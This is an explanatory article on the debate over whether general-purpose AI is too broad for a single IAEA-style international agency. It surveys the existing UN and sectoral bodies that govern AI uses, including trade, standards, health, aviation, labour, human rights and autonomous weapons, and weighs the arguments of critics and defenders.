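# Whether general-purpose AI is too broad for a single international agency

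## What a single AI agency would be, and why its scope is disputed

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) can do many kinds of tasks, and companies can build it into many products. People use it in trade, security, health care, hiring and public administration, each of which already has its own international bodies and rules. Since 2018, a growing number of scholars, company founders and politicians have proposed that states create a single international agency for AI. Their usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to weapons. Critics reply that AI is too broad for one agency. Some defenders agree about AI as a whole and propose an agency only for the catastrophic risks of the most capable models.

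How much force the objection has depends on what a person means by "AI" and by "agency", and both words cover very different things.

### One model, many uses

The nearest technical term to general-purpose AI is "foundation model". *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes foundation models as models trained on large amounts of data for a range of tasks. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most general-purpose models are not frontier models, and a frontier model stops being one when better models overtake it, even if it hasn't changed.

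Suppose a developer trains one model that takes in text and images and produces text. A law firm gives it the terms of a sale and asks for a draft contract. A hospital gives it a chest scan and asks what looks abnormal. An employer gives it four hundred job applications and asks for a ranking, and a software company gives it source code and asks for flaws that an intruder could exploit. All four customers can use the same trained model, but they supply different material and instructions and put different software around it.

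The possible harms have little in common. The contract may contain a clause that no court will uphold, the hospital may miss a tumor, and the ranking may favor men. The list of software flaws helps the company repair its code, but it would be just as useful to someone who had stolen that code. An official who knows how to test a scan reader on patients need not know anything about computer intrusion. But if the model itself has a fault, such as a habit of inventing facts, it affects all four customers, and only the developer can remove it from the model. Some people would govern each use of AI separately because the harms vary, while others would govern the model itself because it is their common source.

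### The parts of an international agency

The International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, has tried to define an international organization. According to Paparinskis (2023), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, such an organization has its own legal personality, with rights and duties separate from those of its members. It is based on a treaty or another instrument of international law. Its members are states and sometimes other entities, and at least one of its organs can express "a will distinct from that of its members". Some jurists on the committee found that last phrase unclear and preferred the Commission's 2011 definition, which omits it. The committee returned to the guideline containing this definition in 2026, and Fife (2026), in *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, reported only one addition,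 a definition of "private party".

The test of a distinct will separates an agency from a forum such as the G7, where governments coordinate but no organ decides for them. However, *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, also counts treaty secretariats and informal groups of states as international organizations. Some of the bodies it reviews would therefore not be agencies in the lawyers' sense.

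The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, gives the agency a mandate, which defines the subjects it may deal with and its powers over them. The agency is to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, so far as it can, that its help serves no military purpose. Its members, 182 states as of September 2026, meet yearly in a General Conference, where each has one vote. A smaller Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions, and the Statute reserves seats on it for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. A Director General heads the secretariat, whose staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets learned on duty. An AI agency on this pattern would reserve board seats for the states with the leading developers, and its staff would see material that those developers guard closely.

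### Research, standards, inspection and enforcement

In *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, an article for The Economist's preview of 2024, Siegele named three favorite templates for an AI body. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) mainly sets standards, CERN, the European physics laboratory, does research, and the IAEA is a "nuclear cop". The word "cop" combines two powers, inspection and enforcement, that work quite differently.

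Research can mean doing science or assessing it. At CERN, states pool money and staff for joint research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses other people's findings without prescribing policy. Several AI proposals follow the IPCC model. According to Maas and Villalobos, Ho and others want a Commission on Frontier AI to establish a scientific position on the risks and opportunities of advanced systems, while Mulgan and others want a Global AI Observatory with a database of incidents and a registry of crucial systems. Such a body places few demands on states, but it needs data. Bak-Coleman and others warn that researchers on digital technology often cannot get the data they need, which puts them in a worse position than climate scientists.

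A standard-setter writes rules for others to apply. The Codex Alimentarius Commission publishes food standards that states recognize but nobody can enforce. The IAEA adopts radiation safety standards, and under Article III of its Statute it applies them to its own operations and to operations that use its materials, services or information. It applies them elsewhere only when a state or the parties to an arrangement ask.

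Inspection by an agency's own staff depends on consent. When the IAEA was new, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) pointed out in *Atoms for Peace* that a state accepted safeguards, the agency's system of accounting and inspection, by signing an agreement for a particular project, not merely by joining. Later treaties, especially the Non-Proliferation Treaty, widened states' obligations to accept safeguards. Trager and others have proposed an AI organization that would largely avoid inspecting companies and would instead certify that a country's own regulator meets international standards. They think this makes industrial secrets less likely to leak.

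Article XII of the IAEA Statute, reprinted in East Germany's law gazette (Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1974), sets out how the agency enforces its rules. Inspectors report breaches to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can suspend a member's rights and privileges, but further coercion is left to the Security Council and to states. Trager and others would also leave enforcement to states, which would put up trade barriers against countries without a certificate. Nindler's proposed International Enforcement Agency would go much further, backed by Security Council force in extreme cases.

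Proposals often combine these powers. OpenAI's founders asked in 2023 for an authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test against safety standards and restrict deployment. Ho and others describe an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards, help states apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Bodies with similar names can also have different powers. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's "International AI Organisation" is a forum that issues non-binding norms (soft law), while Trager and others gave almost the same name to their certifying body.

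One agency can combine several functions, as the IAEA does by supporting research, setting standards and inspecting under one treaty. But the more powers an agency has, the fewer subjects it can probably manage. A scientific panel can report on hiring software one year and cyberattacks the next by recruiting different experts. An inspectorate would need trained staff, a legal right of entry and an agreed test for each subject. The objection that AI is too broad for one agency is therefore much stronger against a worldwide inspectorate than against a panel that writes reports.

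### Specialized agencies, and why the IAEA is not one

UN law has a category for organizations with an assigned field, the specialized agency. Under Article 57 of the United Nations Charter, this is a body established by agreement between governments, with wide international responsibilities in "economic, social, cultural, educational, health, and related fields" and a formal relationship with the UN. Under Article 63, the United Nations Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) and the agency make an agreement setting the terms of that relationship, and the General Assembly must approve the agreement.

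*The UN System Organizations*, a page on the UN Global Marketplace, the UN's procurement portal, lists fifteen specialized agencies, including the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Labour Organization (ILO), ICAO and the International Telecommunication Union. Each has its own governing body, secretariat and budget, and the telecommunication union dates back to 1865, eighty years before the UN. ECOSOC can coordinate them only through consultation and recommendations. If two agencies took up AI in hospitals, ECOSOC could suggest a division of the work but could not impose one.

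Most of these organizations are sectoral bodies, each responsible for a field of activity, such as health or aviation, whatever technology people use in it. An AI agency would instead be responsible for a technology, one that people use in all the other organizations' fields. The IAEA is the obvious precedent, but even in that case the ILO worried in 1957 that the new agency would take over protecting workers from radiation.

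Formally, though, the IAEA is not a specialized agency. The United Nations lists it among "related organizations", along with the World Trade Organization and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The relationship agreement in the IAEA's *The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the United Nations* (1959) took effect on November 14, 1957. The UN recognizes the IAEA in the agreement as an autonomous organization "under the aegis of the United Nations", and the agreement does not mention Articles 57 and 63.

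Diplomats deliberately avoided calling the IAEA a "specialized agency". In the United Nations' *Summary Record of the Thirtieth Meeting* (1957), the minutes of a closed committee session, India's delegate recalls that the General Assembly made this decision after long discussion, and the Soviet delegate says the IAEA stands much closer to the UN than the specialized agencies do. The decision created a legal problem. Article 96 of the Charter lets the General Assembly authorize specialized agencies to seek advisory opinions from the International Court of Justice, and the UN's Legal Counsel doubted that the IAEA qualified. The negotiators agreed that the UN would take "the necessary action" to let the agency put its questions to the Court.

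The status also affects where an organization reports. According to notes published with a chart of the UN system by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, specialized agencies coordinate their work through ECOSOC and a board of chief executives, whereas the IAEA and the OPCW report to the Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA must report every case of non-compliance to both bodies.

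The legal form of an AI agency depends partly on its scope. An organization for AI in schools, clinics and economic development would fit Article 57 of the UN Charter well, and under Article 59 the UN can initiate negotiations to create a new specialized agency. An organization for dangers on the scale of weapons would benefit more from reporting directly to the Security Council, as the IAEA can. Many people in the debate ignore this distinction and call any international body with one assigned field a "specialized agency".

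### From an expert panel to an "IAEA for AI"

The early proposals were mostly modest. In 2018 France and Canada proposed an Intergovernmental Panel on AI, modelled on the IPCC. It became the Global Partnership on AI, a research and policy forum. The same year, Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed an International AI Organisation that would start with little formality and be hosted by a neutral country.

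In spring 2023, OpenAI's founders called for an IAEA for "superintelligence", AI far beyond human ability. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, and others proposed designs that varied widely in scope. According to Maas and Villalobos's review, Chowdhury's proposed body would cover "all aspects of generative AI models", from development to use, and could order companies to change a model or stop using it. Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency would focus on a few concerns, chiefly autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and systems that people might be unable to control or contain. Maas and Villalobos caution that people who borrow designs from decades-old organizations may underestimate how much states now prefer extending existing bodies to founding new ones.

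By March 2024 the Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems were too multifaceted, the actors too varied and the geopolitics too complicated for one global body. Its paper predicts a regime complex instead, a set of overlapping institutions on one subject, none of which has authority over the others. Climate policy already works this way, through treaties, scientific panels, funds and development banks. The paper acknowledges that such institutions can leave gaps and duplicate each other's work, and that a dissatisfied government can turn to whichever forum suits it. Carnegie was forecasting politics more than showing that one agency could not work. The search had also not quite ended, as China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025.

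Critics and defenders of a single agency still disagree on two questions. The first is whether one agency could cover all of AI without either taking over the work of the sectoral bodies or leaving most of AI to them. The second is whether states can define a smaller field for one agency to oversee. The usual candidate is catastrophic risk from frontier AI, meaning very large-scale harm such as mass casualties or a loss of human control over AI, but those who propose this field do not all set the same limits.

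## Which international bodies already deal with AI

Critics who call AI too broad for one agency start from the factual premise that AI already falls within the mandates of many existing bodies. To examine this within the UN, a working group sent a survey to 57 UN entities in late 2023, received 45 replies and interviewed ten of the respondents at more length. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's organization for education, science and culture, led the group. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) presents the results. Respondents included bodies as different as the WHO, the Universal Postal Union and UN Tourism. The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) are not on the list of respondents, and the paper has little on trade and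 shipping.

### The UN's inventory

Respondents named more than fifty laws and other instruments, which the working group sorted by how closely they concern AI. Some are about AI itself, such as WHO's guidance on AI in health. Others deal with a related subject, such as copyright or personal data. The rest are general rules that states could apply to AI, including the main human rights treaties. An annex marks about two dozen of the instruments as binding on states that ratify them, and none of these is about AI itself. That count is slightly too high, because it includes the Sendai Framework on disaster risk, which is voluntary. The group did not present the list as complete, but judging by it, binding UN law covered AI in 2024 only where a treaty on another subject was worded broadly enough to include it.

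The group separately sorted the work of institutions into four functions: assessing the science, agreeing on norms, coordinating and enforcing regulation, and helping countries develop and use AI. It saw gaps in all four. One of the plainest was the lack of any internationally coordinated way for people harmed by AI to seek redress, apart from voluntary efforts to record incidents. The group also noted that countries still disagree about how safe a system must be before it goes on sale. It warned that methods for checking aircraft, ships and nuclear material would not carry over directly, because AI systems are more dispersed and some are freely available.

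The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination called for further deliberation on what the UN's role might be in addressing existential risk and AI-driven attacks against states, but published no plan for either. Most respondents wanted the UN to address other dangers first: biased data, discrimination and the widening gap between countries with and without digital technology.

### Trade and technical standards

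The WTO administers agreements from 1994 on goods, services and intellectual property. These bind all members, and one member can bring a case against another for breaking them. They do not mention AI, but they apply to trade in AI products. For example, under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country's product rules must not restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires, and they should generally build on international standards where these exist. A government that required a costly local test for every imported AI scanner could face a complaint. A model that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, and the rules for services are mostly looser.

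*Moving beyond competition*, by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, examines 143 WTO documents on AI from 2016 to March 2024. The early ones treat AI mainly as an aid to digital trade. Later ones deal more with national security, including measures to protect "critical technology, including robotics and artificial intelligence", and with training for poorer countries. The paper's examples are mostly about using AI, such as to advise farmers or monitor patients, and it describes no trade rule written for AI.

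Because trade law favors international standards, the organizations that write them have more influence than their formal powers suggest. ITU, whose founding treaty covers telecommunications, had published over a hundred AI standards by 2024 and was preparing 120 more, on subjects from network management to smart cities. It often works with specialist bodies, such as the WHO on health and the UN's food agency on farming. Companies take part directly in writing the standards, and ITU can approve one in as little as five weeks under a fast procedure. Its AI standards are voluntary unless a national law makes them compulsory, unlike its Radio Regulations, which bind states. According to the white paper, market forces may not be enough to get standards for basic research adopted, because such research is far from commercial use.

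### Health and transport

Article 21 of WHO's constitution lets its assembly adopt regulations on diagnostic procedures for international use, and these bind every member that doesn't opt out in time. However, the WHO documents on AI in the UN's 2024 list are all guidance. One covers ethics, another covers what regulators should consider, and the third describes the evidence that makers of AI-based medical devices should gather before and after a device goes on sale. WHO has also tied its work to particular uses, such as screening for cervical cancer, and the working group thought this helped gain governments' support.

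Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) adopts standards by a two-thirds vote. A state must follow them or notify ICAO of the differences. ICAO audits how well states oversee aviation but cannot punish them. Other countries can impose penalties. US authorities, for example, may refuse entry to a flight that does not comply with ICAO's standards. In 2024, ICAO was still discussing how the convention's safety provisions apply to AI.

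IMO audits its members in much the same way and has no enforcement power either, though many countries write its standards into their own law. The white paper's annex lists no IMO instrument that concerns AI.

### Work

On June 12, 2026, the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), in which trade unions and employers take part alongside governments, adopted Convention No. 193 on work arranged through digital platforms. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives the vote as 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and the United Kingdom abstained.

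The convention requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor them, evaluate them or generate decisions about their work. If such a decision does a worker serious harm, for instance by suspending an account or withholding pay, the worker can ask for a written explanation and for a review with appropriate human involvement. The text does not mention AI, but eTrade for all, a partnership on online trade, explains that the automated systems it covers may contain AI. The convention will bind only states that ratify it, and only once it is in force. Delegates ran out of time to finish a companion recommendation with detailed guidance.

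The main limit of the ILO's *Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention* (2026) is that it covers only platforms, which Article 1 defines as companies or people that organize or facilitate work through digital technologies "using automated decision-making systems". According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, a platform cannot avoid the convention by hiring through an intermediary or operating from another country. But ordinary employers fall outside the definition, and Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights* points out that their workers can face much the same automated control with different safeguards.

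Those workers have to rely on older, more general ILO rules. The most relevant is probably Convention No. 111 of 1958, which prohibits discrimination in employment. ILO experts regularly examine how states apply the conventions they have ratified, and the organization has complaint procedures.

### Human rights

The human rights treaties bind more states than any AI rule does, and they apply regardless of the technology a government or employer uses. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) supports the system, and a committee of experts supervises each treaty. The working group thought that a biased hiring system could fall under the Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women. In 2020 the committee on racial discrimination adopted recommendations on racial profiling by police that include advice on AI. People can take some complaints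 to these committees, usually after exhausting the courts at home. The treaties place obligations on states, while companies have only what the white paper calls a "responsibility" to respect human rights. Much of OHCHR's work with technology firms consists of papers and recommendations.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is broader than anything else on the UN's list, covering AI systems from research to shutdown. All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, but it is not binding. To support it, UNESCO offers a questionnaire-like assessment that helps governments find gaps in their laws and institutions. About fifty countries had begun using the assessment by 2024.

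The one treaty specifically on AI and human rights comes from outside the UN. The Council of Europe, the organization behind the European Court of Human Rights, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. States that ratify it must keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they address the risks from private companies' use of AI. The convention does not cover national defense.

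### Autonomous weapons

States have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular arms through separate protocols. A group of government experts has led this work since 2017. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the experts have agreed that international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, applies to these weapons and that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them. Support has also grown for banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with that law and restricting the others.

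The experts have not agreed on which weapons they are discussing. In 2025, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it because it might exempt weapons that injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage a target. New Zealand, the United Kingdom and others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" could make the scope too narrow. Bruun and colleagues think states are arguing from their own interests, since the wording will determine which weapons a future rule does not cover.

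In 2025 the chair's phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment" won wide support, but states still disagree about its legal force. Austria and Pakistan think humanitarian law already requires such control. The United States regards it as useful guidance for obeying the law, but not a legal requirement.

The convention's latest review conference ended on November 21, 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Decisions need consensus, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. A campaign group had counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and only then will states decide whether to make it binding.

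Even a binding protocol would probably leave much out. The talks concentrate on humanitarian law, so they are poorly suited to discussing police use of autonomous weapons outside war. Informal consultations in New York in May 2025 drew 96 states, many of which welcomed the chance to discuss police use and the spread of such weapons to armed groups. Most states still considered the weapons convention the best forum for the time being.

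### What the activity amounts to

AI cuts across the mandates of existing international bodies, as critics of a single agency say. That doesn't mean these bodies govern AI well, and whether states need a single agency is a separate question.

The white paper is good evidence on the first point and weak evidence on the second. The working group wrote that it was not assessing the quality of the instruments it listed. It would have struggled to do so impartially, since ITU and UNESCO led it and the paper calls UNESCO's own Recommendation a "global gold standard". The paper's finding that 37 of the 45 respondents use AI or are exploring it concerns the UN's own offices, so it reveals little about regulation. About a quarter of those 37 had no internal guidelines on AI.

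According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025), states have added AI to the agendas of existing organizations and created new forums for it, but most of the resulting commitments are soft law. Only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important of these efforts.

Turobov and colleagues are more hopeful. They compared 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, NATO and the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, using ChatGPT to help identify themes, and concluded that the organizations' approaches complement each other and do not conflict. That may be true of trade and farming, but it is harder to accept for weapons. They quote a UN statement that machines which take lives without human involvement "should be prohibited by international law", while NATO's strategy is about adopting AI safely across allied armed forces. Two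 years later the United States, NATO's strongest member, opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules on such weapons. Organizations can use the same general words, such as "trust" and "responsible", and still disagree when they have to choose specific rules.

A body's role in governing AI is better judged by whether its rules cover the system in question, whether anyone checks compliance, and what happens after a breach. Aviation has rules, compliance checks and consequences for breaches, but ICAO had yet to work out what its rules require of AI. The ILO adopted a treaty on platform work about three years after putting the subject on its agenda, so an established body can act fairly quickly when most of its members want it to. The weapons talks have lasted more than three times as long without producing a binding rule. Existing bodies seem to differ from one another at least as much as they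 differ from any agency that states might create.

### One model in a clinic, a bank and an army

Suppose a developer sells the same general-purpose model to three customers in other countries. A medical company builds it into a tool that marks possible tumors on chest scans. A bank uses it to rank job applicants, and an arms manufacturer puts it into a system that picks out targets in drone video.

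Among international bodies, WHO has the best claim to deal with the diagnostic tool, but each country's medical regulator decides whether hospitals may buy it. That regulator can follow WHO's framework on how a maker should train, test and monitor such a device. If it demands far more than other regulators do, the exporting country may have a case at the WTO. If the developer replaces the model inside the tool, the regulator's approval was for the tool with the old model, and no binding international rule requires the developer to warn the authorities in every country where hospitals use the tool.

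The bank's hiring tool concerns both the ILO and the human rights committees. If the bank's home state has ratified the conventions on employment discrimination and on discrimination against women, that state must act against discrimination in hiring. A woman whom the tool marked down because of her sex might eventually take her case to a UN committee, if her state accepts such complaints. Her complaint would be against her state for failing to protect her, because the committee has no authority over the bank or the foreign developer.

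ILO Convention No. 193 covers digital labor platforms, so it would not help someone applying for a job at a bank that recruits its own staff. Once the convention was in force and his country had ratified it, a delivery driver whose app suspended his account could demand an explanation and a human review. No ILO convention gives the bank's applicants the same right. If the AI model used in hiring was already biased when the bank bought access to it, no international body has the task of deciding who should be held responsible.

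The rules for the targeting system depend on who makes the final decision. The weapons talks deal with systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. If the software only draws a box around a vehicle and an officer decides whether to fire, the system is probably outside their scope. Humanitarian law still governs the attack. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also check whether a new weapon is lawful, but each state reviews its own weapons and no outside inspector checks the result. Nobody has authority to decide how long the officer must study the image, or how much he must know about the model's errors, before his approval counts as human judgment. The General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026, but that is still far from setting a rule on this point.

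If the model tends to misread grainy images, the flaw could affect both the scans and the drone video, and a hospital might well notice it first. The medical regulator could order the company to withdraw its tool, but it would have no international duty to alert the army and might not know that the army uses the same model. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination expected that certifying general-purpose systems would require several agencies to work together, each with rules for its own sector. Those agencies would first have to know where the model is in use. The developer may be the only one with a full list of customers, and no binding international rule requires it to share that list.

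## The argument that one agency would overreach or govern only a slice

Critics of a single AI agency look at this crowd of existing bodies and conclude that no one organization could take on AI. They reach the conclusion by different routes and none of them sets it out step by step, but most of their reasoning fits the following argument:

1. The risks of AI differ from one use to another.
2. Each use therefore needs its own experts, its own group of member states and its own legal instruments.
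3. An agency with a mandate wide enough for every use would collide with the bodies that already govern those uses.
4. An agency with a mandate narrow enough to avoid those collisions would leave most of AI out.
5. So no single agency fits AI.

Critics expect an agency with a wide mandate to overreach and one with a narrow mandate to govern only a slice of AI, though they have written far more about the wide mandate. The argument also assumes that an agency should cover most of AI, a premise missing from the list. Without that premise, a narrow agency might still do its job well.

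### Who makes the argument

Nabil, a policy analyst in Washington, gives the plainest version of this argument in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, using three problems that have little in common. Autonomous weapons fall under arms control, facial recognition and surveillance under human rights, and the concentration of AI in a handful of countries under development policy. A limit on weapons would not help a country without data centers, and a development fund would not restrain police surveillance. Nabil therefore wants the UN to start AI projects inside its existing agencies, concentrate on voluntary frameworks and help poorer countries deal with AI on their own terms.

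Nabil adds that a wide mandate makes agreement harder. When the General Assembly first took up a resolution on autonomous weapons, in late 2023, five countries voted against it, including India and Russia, and eight abstained, including China and Israel. The resolution was not binding and covered a single subject. He infers that states would find it even harder to agree on vaguely defined risks from AI in general. He acknowledges that the vote is also evidence that a narrow subject does not guarantee agreement.

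Nabil argues against an agency "without a specific mandate". He accepts that some problems may eventually need new institutions, inside or outside the UN. His essay makes a good case against a wide mandate but offers very little against a narrow one.

In their Carnegie Endowment paper on a regime complex, Klein and Patrick divide the work by function, whereas Nabil divides it by use. They want institutions to assess the science, set standards, spread the benefits of AI and protect collective security. The IAEA already combines several functions, so needing several doesn't rule out a single agency. Their stronger argument is about membership. A scientific panel benefits from including every country, but a security agreement may be possible only among a few governments, and standards are hard to write without the companies that build the models. Only states that endorse the OECD's AI principles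 can join the Global Partnership on AI, which is one reason Klein and Patrick doubt that it will soon become an authoritative scientific body. They compare AI to electricity, which affects all of society, and would rather make existing organizations "AI literate" than create one to write standards for every use.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, describe AI policy as a set of loosely connected problems that arise when people hand tasks to autonomous systems. They don't think institutions always need to work together, since diplomats who negotiate on autonomous weapons and engineers who write risk-management standards for businesses have little reason to consult each other. Working separately does harm when several institutions answer the same question, for instance by publishing rival sets of AI principles.

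They think an "IAEA for AI" would need unprecedented powers, including access to what private companies are developing, and that AI might change too fast for the agency's mandate to last. They would rather strengthen the existing institutions, which they call a weak regime complex, by getting them to share information, agree on targets and settle conflicts. The OECD could supply expert guidance as a stopgap. They cite climate policy as a precedent, where states failed for decades to reach a meaningful global agreement and then, after the 2009 Copenhagen conference, relied more on action by many governments, cities and companies. They admit that AI is more contentious and more exposed to rivalry between states than climate policy.

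The strongest support for having many bodies comes from the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) call consolidation premature and take the internet as their model, a network of networks in which traffic can take another route when one fails. They see duplicated work between institutions as a natural experiment. In 2023, for example, the G7 adopted a code of conduct for companies that develop advanced models. The OECD then developed a system for companies to report on how they apply it, and about fifty governments outside the G7 joined a group that supports the code. Kerry and colleagues think a larger central organization might have got stuck in bureaucracy and tension between great powers.

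### Risks, experts and members

The claim that AI's risks differ by use is older than today's general-purpose models. As Cihon, Maas and Kemp recount in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Stone and others objected in 2016 that AI was a collection of disparate technologies with different risks in different industries. That was a fair description at the time, when the programs that recognized tumors and played Go were separate systems. It fits general-purpose models less well because, although some harms still depend on the setting, a model's dangerous abilities are present wherever it is used.

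The Brookings paper contains some of the best evidence for this, although Kerry and colleagues favor many bodies. They stress that developers do not fully understand their own models, and that the models' skill at writing code came as a surprise. Other people can also add abilities after release by training a model further. A regulator who deals with only one use would struggle to notice such changes. Kerry and colleagues also reject the comparison of AI with electricity, which created no immediate risk to national security. AI that predicts the shapes of proteins can help find new drugs, but also help someone develop a biological weapon.

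*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) divides AI into strategic AI and everything else. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. In strategic AI, rival blocs confront each other through military programs, intelligence sharing and export controls on chips. In the rest of AI, overlapping institutions work much as they do in other fields. If that is right, AI splits into two fields rather than dozens, though an agency for the strategic one would have great trouble getting the rivals to join.

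The second step of the argument, that each use needs its own experts, members and instruments, is weakest on experts. A body that judges diagnostic tools needs machine-learning specialists as well as doctors, and those specialists are in high demand. Cihon and colleagues point out that in a fragmented system every organization has to hire its own. An AI agency would instead have to hire doctors, labor lawyers and aviation engineers. A pool of machine-learning specialists on loan to WHO or the ILO would need no authority over anyone and would probably cost less than either arrangement.

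Differences over membership are harder to overcome. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, coded fifteen AI institutions and agreements by who may take part and what they emphasize. None of the eight from Western and like-minded countries makes development its central concern, whereas six of the other seven received the highest score for it. All eight lean toward rights and safety, and most of them screen members by shared values or cover one region. The researchers based the scores on their own reading of public documents and did not formally test whether other readers would agree, but the contrast is large. A single agency would have to satisfy governments that want quite different things from it.

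A single organization could still have different instruments with different members. States can sign a general framework treaty and then join only the protocols they accept, as they already do under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Cihon and colleagues think this kind of modular design might work for AI.

### Overlap and collision

Institutions that deal with AI already overlap. Guey and colleagues cite a study by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg, who coded more than a hundred AI institutions and found no hierarchy among them and only a weak division of labor. At least four organizations write technical standards for AI, and Roberts and colleagues note that companies can choose whichever suits them. The case against a wide mandate therefore has to show that a new agency would conflict with existing bodies, not just cover the same subjects. Two bodies conflict when obeying one makes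 it harder to obey the other, or when they dispute which of them is in charge.

Policies also conflict when there is no broad agency. Cihon and colleagues give the example of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, states encouraged the use of HFCs to replace chemicals that destroy ozone, even though HFCs contribute strongly to global warming. No institution had the authority to reconcile ozone policy with climate policy, and states took almost thirty years to agree on a correction.

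The same paper also has evidence for the critics. The WTO is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking its rules, although it never claimed authority over the environment. A strong AI agency might have a similar effect on other organizations. WHO officials, for example, could put off work on diagnostic tools while they waited to see what the agency would do.

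Much therefore depends on the agency's powers. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) propose a lead organization that would start with non-binding recommendations and arrange how existing bodies divide the work. They would let a body such as the OECD or UNESCO take this role, and they consider a new institution counterproductive if one of these can do it. Such an organization could cover all of AI without displacing other bodies, but governments could ignore it. Roberts and colleagues observe that states faced no consequences for failing to apply UNESCO's Recommendation.

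An agency with binding powers over every use of AI could set rules that conflict with those of existing regulators. If it set one test for chest-scan software and national medical regulators, following WHO's guidance, set another, the manufacturer would have to pass both, or governments would have to decide which test applied. International law limits how far an organization may stray from its assigned field, but two organizations can make conflicting demands without either leaving its own field.

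The agency could avoid much of this by testing models before release and leaving each use to the regulator for that sector. Its testing would affect every customer of a model, but it would never decide whether a hospital may use the model or an employer may rely on it. Critics leave this option out of their dilemma because they sort mandates only by the number of uses covered. Some disputes would remain. For example, if the agency approved a model and a medical regulator then found it unsafe for reading scans, someone would still have to decide whether the fault lay in the model or in the tool built on it.

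### Breadth as a reason for one agency

Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same breadth. Huang, a legal researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, points out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) that a model trained in Silicon Valley can be used in Nairobi within seconds. Because national rules differ, developers can move to the weakest jurisdiction, multinational companies face conflicting requirements, and some problems are not covered by any country's rules. Huang also doubts that generalist international bodies have the technical knowledge for questions such as whether anyone can explain an automated decision.

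Huang's answer is to make WAICO, the organization that China proposed in 2025, a treaty body that sets minimum safety standards, checks compliance and helps poorer countries obtain technology. States would begin with a framework treaty and add stricter obligations through protocols. Subsidiary bodies, including one to evaluate frontier models, would have their own voting rules. Erdélyi and Goldsmith similarly argue that when one country's AI policy affects people in other countries, coordination should extend as far as the effects do and start before governments adopt diverging policies that are hard to undo.

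Huang's main examples of fragmentation are differences between national laws: the EU's AI Act, the American patchwork of federal and state rules, and China's separate regulations for different kinds of AI. Several sectoral bodies could reduce these differences, each in its own field, so the examples don't show that a single organization is needed. A stronger reason for one would be a problem that crosses fields, such as a flaw that a hospital discovers in a model that an army also uses. Huang mentions regulatory blind spots but gives no example of this kind. Huang would also limit WAICO to civil AI and leave military uses to other treaties. Even this comprehensive agency would therefore govern only a slice of AI, though a very large one, and the army might still not learn of the flaw.

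Huang also wants both wide membership and binding rules, but Cihon and colleagues expect that a central body would have to restrict its membership or weaken its rules. Trade talks show how adding countries can slow agreement. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, while the 125 parties in the round that began in 1986 took 91 months. The later talks were also more complicated, so the number of parties can't fully explain the difference. A framework treaty makes it easier to begin, but the countries with the leading developers could sign it and then refuse the protocols that would restrict those developers.

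### What each side assumes about coordination

Both sides know that some AI problems cross institutional boundaries. They disagree about what gets institutions to work together.

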